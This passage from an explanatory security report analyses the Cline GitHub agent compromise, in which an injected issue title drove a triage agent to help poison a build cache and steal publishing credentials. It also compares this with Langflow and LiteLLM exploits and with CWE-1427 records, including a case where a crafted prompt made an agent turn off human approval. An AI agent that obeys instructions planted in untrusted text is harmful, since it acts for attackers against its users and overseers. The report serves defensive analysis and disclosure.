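But the agent and the nightly jobs shared a cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded files so that jobs don't have to fetch them again. Any job that runs on a project's main branch can read from this cache and add to it. A job can't overwrite an existing entry, but when the cache grows beyond 10 GB, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker who controlled the agent could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the real files, then store altered files under the same names. That night, a publishing job would load the altered files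 and run the attacker's code, which could then read the credentials.

Until 20 November 2025, GitHub cleared oversized caches only once every 24 hours, which made this trick much harder. Khan had already released Cacheract, a free tool for attacking the cache, and since December it has also automated the faster method.

The nightly credentials also worked for Cline's main releases. The two marketplaces that supply Cline to Visual Studio Code and similar editors tie each credential to a publisher rather than to a single extension. The nightly and normal versions of Cline's command-line program belonged to the same package on npm, a public software registry. The agent's permissions looked modest, so a security review of the agent alone could easily have missed that an attacker could use an issue title to release software to millions of developers.

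### Thirty-nine days without a reply

Most of the dates below come from Khan. The dates of his tests and the January attack come from an investigation by the security researcher Michael Bargury. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) explains the mistake with the npm token, a publishing credential.

| Date | Days since report | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 Dec 2025 | −11 | Cline adds the agent |
| 1 Jan 2026 | 0 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
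| 2 Jan | 1 | Khan tests the attack on a public copy of the project |
| 8 Jan | 7 | Khan emails a Cline developer and gets no answer |
| 18 Jan | 17 | Khan messages Cline's chief executive and gets no answer |
| 28 Jan | 27 | An unknown person attacks the real repository |
| 31 Jan–3 Feb | 30–33 | Nightly publishing jobs fail in an unusual way |
| 7 Feb | 37 | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
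| 9 Feb | 39 | Khan publishes; Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes but deletes the wrong npm token |
| 10 Feb | 40 | An anonymous emailer tells Khan they have working credentials |
| 11 Feb | 41 | Cline tells Khan it has replaced all the credentials |
| 17 Feb | 47 | The unauthorised version stays on npm for about eight hours |

Once Cline acted, it removed the agent in half an hour, so the difficulty of the fix doesn't explain why the flaw stayed open for 39 days. The company later told Khan that its response time had been "unacceptable".

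Khan published without waiting the usual 90 days, which would have delayed his post until 1 April. Somebody had probably already stolen the credentials by 9 February, but his post led Cline to replace the two credentials for the editor marketplaces. The Cline extension had more than five million installations, so an attacker could have done far more damage with those two than with the npm token.

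### Khan's post or his tests

Early accounts suggested that an attacker had read Khan's post and acted on it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), published two days after the unauthorised release, says that an unknown actor exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it. This interpretation is based on the post having come before the release, and it would fit Rescorla's warning that publication leads to more attacks.

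It doesn't fit how the attack worked, though. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes of the post and stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache the same day. A reader of the post would have had half an hour to open an issue and alter the cache, and would then have needed a nightly job to run before Cline cut off the cache. The thief almost certainly took the credentials before the post. Snyk's article itself mentions the strange failures in the nightly jobs from 31 January.

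Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found direct evidence of an earlier attack. He searched GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity that keeps events even after users delete or rename things. At 03:51 UTC on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post, an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation account opened an issue on the real Cline repository, with injected instructions in the title. The issue was closed about five minutes later under the new title "user error".

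The attacker very likely copied Khan's test, although the archive's dates alone don't show this. Khan confirmed that his test repository had been public "until recently". His tests of 2 January told the agent to install a helper program with an invented name, and the title of 28 January used the same name and the same method of fetching the program. Two people who found the flaw independently are very unlikely to have chosen the same name. Briefly's *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes Khan as saying that "a different actor found my PoC on my test repository".

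The attacker may also have taken the second half of the method from Khan. Khan had been checking Cline's public job logs since his report and recognised traces of Cacheract in the failed nightly jobs. It is unclear which night the theft succeeded.

The evidence about who published the package is weaker. Bargury's post attributes both the January attack and the February release to the same account with high confidence. His working notes, mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), give medium confidence that the attacker found the flaw through Khan's tests and low confidence that the same account published the package, because nothing directly links the two. The shared name is a good reason to raise the medium rating but not the low one, because somebody else could have obtained the token.

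Bargury used Raptor, a version of Claude Code for security work, and writes in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise* that it identified the malicious account and issue within five minutes. Another reason for caution is that one of Raptor's drafts attributed the account to Khan with medium confidence. Khan then told Bargury which accounts were his and denied that this was one of them.

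### What the attacker wanted

The unauthorised version differed from the previous one in a single instruction, which installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, alongside Cline. The Cline program itself was byte-for-byte identical. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Bargury thinks a bug hunter probably published the unauthorised version as a demonstration.

Bargury also cites as evidence an attempt the account made on 27 January, the day before it attacked Cline. It tried another kind of injection, through the name of a code branch, on a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic. He says New Relic had set up that repository for bug hunters to attack. The anonymous email of 10 February also fits his theory, if the same person sent it, because a thief who wanted to use the credentials would have had little reason to reveal that they still worked.

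Still, a bug hunter could have shown that the attack worked by publishing a version that did nothing. Whoever published this version installed OpenClaw, a powerful program, on strangers' computers without asking. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, warns that OpenClaw has access to the terminal and the whole disk, and keeps running in the background after the user removes Cline. OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29 also had a critical flaw, although the install instruction fetched the newest version. Snyk writes that the attacker did not weaponise OpenClaw.

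Cline says that the package contained no malicious code, while OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026) lists it in a database of malicious packages. Whatever the motive, somebody used prompt injection against a real project without permission. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* still attributes the attack to an "unknown actor".

The number of victims is also uncertain. Likhith counted about 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised version. The headline of LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), taken from another blog, treats each download as a separate computer. But one computer can download a package many times, and build servers often download it again for every job. Mirrors and security scanners download packages too.

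The AI Incident Database includes a report that gives Cline's usual traffic as about 90,000 downloads a week. In an average eight hours, npm would therefore record

90,000 × 8 ÷ 168 ≈ 4,300

downloads. The reported 4,000 is roughly what one would expect on an ordinary day, automated traffic included, so it is better read as an upper limit on the number of affected computers. Some people did receive OpenClaw, since Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in its installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*.

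Likhith's company, StepSecurity, flagged the release after 14 minutes, but Cline took nearly eight hours to publish a clean version. StepSecurity sells a check that, by default, blocks any package version less than two days old. Teams with such a rule would have avoided the unauthorised version, but the rule can also delay an urgent security fix.

### Deleting the wrong token

Fixing a flaw doesn't recover data that has already leaked. If a criminal has Dana's tenant's bank details, blocking pictures in her email summaries won't get them back. But the owner of a stolen credential can revoke it, so when a flaw may have exposed credentials, revoking them is part of the fix.

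Cline's other repairs were thorough. It removed the agent, so no reworded title could work, and it took the cache out of the jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also replaced the credentials for both editor marketplaces. But for npm, the team deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's token page for organisations, which didn't list the exposed token and showed no active ones.

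The anonymous email gave Cline another chance to notice the problem. The sender claimed to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces, and Khan forwarded the claim the same day. Cline replied that it had revoked everything. It had also audited every release since 21 December, including 41 on npm, and found none unauthorised. The audit was good evidence that nobody had yet published with the stolen credentials, but not that the credentials had stopped working.

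A direct test would have shown whether the exposed token still worked. Before discarding its own copy, Cline could have used the token to make a harmless request and checked that npm refused it. Any team that replaces credentials after a leak can run the same test in minutes.

Cline had also told Khan that its main releases needed a maintainer's approval. That rule covered only Cline's own release process, so someone who stole the token could still publish straight to npm.

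After the attack, Cline switched its npm publishing to OpenID Connect, according to The Hacker News (2026). With this method, GitHub proves the identity of each publishing job to npm, so Cline doesn't need to store a long-lived token. But Likhith reports that all earlier legitimate releases already used OpenID Connect, and that its absence was one reason his company noticed the unauthorised release. If he is right, Cline had already adopted the safer method before the attack, but it could not protect users until Cline also revoked the old token.

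### Three alternatives

Attackers could use the flaw from 21 December, and Cline's users remained exposed until the company revoked the right token on 17 February. The exposure window was therefore

11 + 39 + 8 = 58 days

with 11 days before Khan's report, 39 until Cline removed the agent and eight more until it revoked the token. The table shows how three changes would have affected the window. The first assumes that Cline would have made the whole repair on the day it replied.

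| Change | Window | Days saved | Would it have prevented the unauthorised release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline replies within a week, on 8 January | 18 days | 40 | Almost certainly |
| Khan keeps his tests private | 58 days | 0 | Only if the attacker would not have found the flaw alone |
| Cline revokes the right token on 9 February | 50 days | 8 | Yes, unless the thief had another working credential |

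If Cline had replied within a week, it would have closed the flaw by 8 January, 20 days before the first known attack. Even deleting the wrong token would probably have done no harm then, because there is no sign that anyone had stolen the credentials by that date.

Private tests would have cut the time attackers could see a tested method while the flaw was open from 38 days to the half hour between Khan's post and the removal of the agent. They would not have shortened the window itself, because the flaw and the token would have lasted just as long. Visible tests can do the same kind of harm as publication (D in the earlier balance), but weeks earlier, when the researcher believes the flaw is still secret.

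Bargury's notes advise researchers to keep test repositories private even while they wait for a vendor. On GitHub, a fork of a public project is also public. Khan had put some of his test code in such a fork, so he would have needed a separate private copy to follow this advice.

It is hard to say whether secrecy would have stopped this attacker. Khan points out that the security company Aikido had already described the exact misconfiguration pattern in its PromptPwnd research. Cline's workflow file was public, so anyone who knew the pattern could look for projects that matched it. Khan found the flaw within about ten days of its introduction, and the January attacker was already trying injections on other GitHub projects. But there was no known attack on Cline in the 38 days before 28 January. The tests gave the attacker a vulnerable target and wording that worked, which probably saved at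 least some days of searching.

Correct revocation would have shortened the 58-day window by only eight days, or 14%. But it would probably have prevented all the known harm to Cline's users, because the thief didn't publish anything until the last day.

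## Langflow and LiteLLM: a comparison with ordinary flaws in AI software

Whoever stole Cline's credentials almost certainly did so before Khan published. In the spring of 2026, attackers targeted two other open-source AI programs, Langflow and LiteLLM, within days of their flaws becoming public. These attacks used ordinary coding mistakes, the kind Rescorla wrote about in 2004, instead of prompt injection, so they make a useful comparison. Nobody has reported criminals using the published attacks on Copilot or ChatGPT, and good fixes are only one possible reason for the difference.

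### Twenty hours and 36 hours

Langflow lets people build AI applications by connecting boxes on a screen. An owner can make an application public so visitors can run it without logging in. The flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let visitors send the server their own application as well, and the server would run any code it contained, so a single request was enough to take control of the server.

The advisory appeared on GitHub at 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that the security company's researchers set up honeypots within hours. These decoy servers ran the vulnerable version of Langflow at several cloud providers. The first attack reached them at 16:04 the next day, just under 20 hours after the advisory. No working exploit was on GitHub yet, but the advisory gave attackers enough information by naming the vulnerable address and explaining how the code got in.

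Over 48 hours, the decoys received attacks from six internet addresses. Four sent the same test, probably for one operator. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so they probably also shared an operator, and there may have been only two attackers. Less than 25 hours after the advisory, one address began copying a decoy's settings, where a real Langflow server usually keeps passwords and API keys.

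LiteLLM is a gateway between a company's software and the AI models it pays for, and it stores the company's keys for those models. To check the key sent with a request, LiteLLM inserted it directly into an SQL command, so an attacker could send SQL in place of a key. The developers fixed this SQL injection flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in version 1.83.7 by using a parameterised query. David C says language models have no equivalent fix.

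Clark (2026), in *CVE-2026-42208*, reports that the first attack came 36 hours and seven minutes after the advisory entered GitHub's global database on 24 April, when automatic alerts could pick it up. LiteLLM's maintainers had posted the advisory on the project's own page on 20 April, 127 hours before the attack. The shorter figure is useful to defenders who wait for alerts, but it may make the attackers look faster than they were.

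The LiteLLM attacker went straight to the three tables that hold keys and settings. When one table name returned nothing, the attacker tried again with the correct capital letters. Clark concludes that the attacker had read the program's database design or had help from a language model. The developers' patch notes had also singled out those three tables. Sysdig didn't see anyone use a stolen key afterwards, and Clark doesn't call the attack a confirmed compromise.

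Sysdig sells software that detects such attacks, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but it also published the attackers' addresses and the exact times. The attacks may have begun before its decoys recorded them, since someone may have attacked a real server first.

### CISA's list of exploited flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and sets a deadline for federal agencies to deal with each one. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* gives the date CISA listed the Langflow flaw, and a separate GCVE (2026) entry gives the date for LiteLLM.

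| Flaw | Advisory | First attack seen | CISA listing | Federal deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Langflow, CVE-2026-33017 | 17 March | 18 March | 25 March | 8 April |
| LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 20 April on the project's page, 24 April in GitHub's database | 26 April | 8 May | 11 May |

CISA listed the two flaws 7 and 12 days after the first attacks that Sysdig saw, so an organisation that waited for the listing before updating would have updated after attacks had begun in both cases.

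CISA has listed other flaws in both products. According to Sysdig, it listed another Langflow flaw in May 2025, and ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports a further one in August 2026. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* covers a second LiteLLM flaw. In total, attackers have exploited at least five flaws in the two programs. A developer can permanently fix an ordinary coding mistake, but attackers then use another, much as Cato's researchers did with Copilot.

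### Why these flaws suit mass attacks

Someone attacking Langflow servers doesn't need to know who the victims are. A scanning program sends the same request to one internet address after another. Each vulnerable server runs the attacker's command and sends back the result, so the attacker learns immediately which attempts succeeded.

In the boiler quotation example, by contrast, the attacker has to get an email into Dana's mailbox and wait for her to ask for a summary. The assistant then has to include the email and follow its instructions. If any step fails, the attacker hears nothing and can't tell which one to change.

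Slow updates make mass attacks more rewarding. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days, and notes that data science teams, who run many Langflow servers, may not follow the usual schedule. Suppose 2,000 vulnerable servers are reachable from the internet and the number still unpatched halves every 20 days. About 1,930 are still exposed after one day, when the attacks begin, 1,520 on day eight, when CISA lists the flaw, and 930 on day 22, the federal patching deadline.

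Attackers also need less time than they used to. Ablon and Bogart's median of 22 days to write an exploit no longer applies to flaws as simple as these. Sysdig cites Zero Day Clock project data showing that the median time from disclosure to exploitation fell from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024.

An exploit against a hosted assistant has usually stopped working by the day it is published. A criminal who copied ReLeak on the day Cato published it would have found all three routes closed. The Word worm and GitLost were exceptions.

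Users of hosted assistants face most of the danger before publication, while the vendor is working on the repair. A count of attacks after publication would miss a criminal who independently found Copilot's font route during the 140-day repair. Such a count works well for Langflow but reveals little about Copilot, because hardly any targets remain by the time an attack is published.

Installed coding agents are in between. Some users keep running an old version, as Langflow operators do. But a coding agent on a laptop doesn't normally answer requests from strangers, and an attacker still has to place text where the agent will read it.

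### The records filed as prompt injection

Public vulnerability records are one place to look for real attacks. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) sorts flaws by cause, and its category for prompt injection is *CWE-1427*. GCVE listed 19 flaws in that category in mid-October 2026 and 29 a month later.

CISA adds an exploitation status to most records. "None" means CISA knows of no attack or public demonstration, "poc" means a demonstration is public, and "active" means attackers are using the flaw. The table covers 25 of the 29 records. Their statuses come from GCVE, including its older entries, and from OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026).

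| CISA status | Records | Products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools (3), Eclipse Theia (2), GitLab (2), Salesforce Agentforce Vibes (2), Salesforce Anypoint Code Builder (2), Context7, HCL AION, Johnson Controls EasyIO, MCP Calculate Server, Microsoft Edge for iOS, Vibe-Trading, Vikunja |
| Poc | 6 | DeepSeek-Reasonix, LangAlpha, Lavish, nnU-Net, OpsTree REMS, Windsurf |
| Active | 0 | |
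| Not yet assessed in mid-October | 1 | MoviePilot |

For LiteLLM, by contrast, the status in MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* is "active", dated the day CISA listed the flaw.

The nnU-Net record resembles the Cline case. nnU-Net, an image-analysis software project, used an AI agent to sort new GitHub issues, and anyone with a GitHub account could give the agent instructions by opening an issue. The record appeared in May 2026, three months after the unauthorised Cline release. Its status is "poc" (proof of concept), so CISA knew of a demonstration but no attack.

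A status of "none" is weaker evidence than it looks. CISA assigned it to one of the Amazon flaws 14 minutes after the record appeared, and the status was still "none" in November. Context7 also has "none", although its record links to a page labelled as containing an exploit. The LiteLLM record suggests that CISA changes a status when it learns of an attack, but someone has to notice the attack first.

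The sample is also too small to show that criminals avoid prompt injection. If attackers exploited these flaws at the 1.3% rate in VulnCheck's count, the chance of finding no exploited flaw among the 24 assessed records would be

(1 − 0.013)²⁴ ≈ 73%

So we would probably see no "active" record even if criminals used these flaws as often as any others. We would need about 229 records for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

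CISA also judged that attackers could not automate the attack in 18 of the 24 records. This fits the contrast with Langflow and gives criminals a reason to prefer other flaws, whether or not the vendors' fixes work.

### What the category leaves out

CWE-1427 covers only part of the problem. According to the guidance that GCVE reproduces, a different category may fit when the prompt includes third-party material that the developer shouldn't have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". That describes nearly every attack on Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini discussed so far.

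Amazon gave different labels to two similar flaws that it announced three days apart, both in one of its toolkits for building agents. In each, a crafted prompt could make the model change a setting it should not have had access to. One setting turned off the request for human approval, and AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) calls this flaw prompt injection. The other redirected web requests through an attacker's server, which put the credentials in those requests at risk. AWS (2026) calls that flaw "incorrect authorization", although it gives indirect prompt injection as an example of how an attacker could trigger it.

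OSV's *CVE-2026-55743* describes how instructions in a malicious email, document or calendar event could make an agent run commands on the user's computer. The record is categorized under command injection and incomplete blocklists, but not under CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection. The two categories are defensible because a developer fixes this flaw by correcting the list of permitted commands, but they don't show that an attacker would exploit it through prompt injection.

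The 25 records don't include EchoLeak, the other Copilot flaws, or the Gemini CLI and Claude Code flaws that received CVEs in 2026. They also don't include the real attack on Cline. The original reports of Comment and Control had no CVE, so it can't be in any category.

The category also includes flaws that have little to do with text hidden by a stranger. The Johnson Controls record describes an attacker who already has high privileges on the computer and tricks a program into loading the wrong file. In the OpsTree case, a logged-in user gets the assistant to reveal its own instructions.

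According to the tracker vuln.today, none of the 17 flaws it lists under CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection, is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. This is the best available evidence on whether the catalogue contains a prompt injection flaw, but it is incomplete because one could be listed under another category. Finding it would mean reading how attackers carried out each attack. AI software can also be listed for ordinary flaws, as Langflow and LiteLLM are, so its presence in the catalogue isn't evidence of prompt injection.

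### Recognising a copied technique

Attackers clearly use what researchers and developers publish about ordinary flaws, as the Langflow attackers did when they worked from the advisory. The clearest case of this with prompt injection is Cline, where the attacker's issue title contained a program name that Khan had invented for his test.

To establish reuse, investigators need to find an unusual feature of a published attack in a later real one. ZombieAgent's separate set of web addresses for each position in a password would be good evidence of copying if it appeared in a real attack. Many people could think of white text on a white background independently, so it isn't good evidence of copying.

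Investigators can search public websites for prompt injection payloads, but finding one shows only that somebody tried an injection. It may be a researcher's test or a joke, and investigators can't tell from the page whether an assistant read it or obeyed it. To measure success, they would need the assistant's logs or evidence from a victim, such as a stolen password that someone later used.

A web search also misses most of the places where the attacks in these cases began. EchoLeak, ReLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by email, and others came through calendar invitations, phone notifications and shared documents. So even if a search found few copied payloads on public websites, criminals might still have used the research.

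### Testing "no known exploitation"

When vendors announce a fix, they often say they know of no attacks. This doesn't show that the fix worked, because in most of these cases nobody knew of an attack before the fix either.

Silence after a fix is informative only if a failed fix would probably have led to a public report. Let a be the chance that criminals would use the flaw if the fix had failed, d the chance that somebody would then detect them, and r the chance that the public would hear about it. If the fix failed, the chance of hearing nothing is

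S = 1 − a × d × r

The next table uses invented numbers. It assumes that a fix initially seems as likely to have worked as to have failed, and that a working fix is always followed by silence.

| Situation | a | d | r | S | Chance that the fix worked, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A server that attackers can scan, with decoys in place | 80% | 90% | 90% | 35% | 74% |
| A hosted assistant whose vendor holds the logs | 20% | 30% | 50% | 97% | 51% |

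Silence is fairly good news in the first row, but in the second it raises our confidence by about one percentage point, because we would very likely have heard nothing either way.

The three letters correspond to three rival explanations, each with different predictions. Criminals may not be interested, perhaps because ordinary phishing already pays well (a low a). They may be attacking without anyone noticing (a low d). Or only the vendor may be able to find out, and it may not look or may not tell anyone (a low r).

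| Explanation for the silence | What we should observe |
|---|---|
| The fix works | Attackers keep trying and fail, and they succeed against unrepaired copies |
| Criminals aren't interested | Hardly anyone tries, even against unrepaired copies |
| Nobody detects the attacks | Decoys catch attacks of a kind that real customers never reported |
| Only the vendor can see the attacks | An outside review of the vendor's logs finds attacks that were never made public |

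The unrepaired copies help researchers tell whether a fix works or attackers just aren't interested. For Langflow, Sysdig could install the vulnerable version and wait for attacks. Researchers could do the same with an old version of a coding agent by letting it read issues in a public test repository that contains made-up credentials. If attackers steal those credentials while the current version resists the same text, the fix is protecting the current version.

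Only the vendor can run this test on a hosted assistant, because outsiders can't run last month's Copilot. Dana's vendor could create 500 mailboxes for invented letting agents, publish their addresses on property websites and have the assistant summarise the mail every morning. Half the mailboxes would keep the old picture flaw. Every mailbox would contain a login that exists nowhere else, so anyone who tried to use it would have stolen it. If attackers took logins only from the unrepaired half, the fix would have passed a real test. If they took none from either half, the vendor would learn that few criminals were using this method against such targets, but not whether the fix was strong.

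The experiment could still miss targeted attacks, because a criminal who wants one law firm's documents won't write to 500 invented letting agents. The experiment is better at detecting mass fraud, which is also the kind of crime that Langflow provides a comparison for.

Logs can help with past attacks if they exist, but customers had no audit logs of changes to Copilot's memory. A vendor can search its own logs for a known attack route, for example by looking for unusually long addresses, but can't easily search for a variant that nobody has reported. An outside reviewer with access to the logs could at least check whether the vendor searched for the published attack and its obvious variants. The reviewer could also report the number of attempts before and after the fix without revealing any customer's data.
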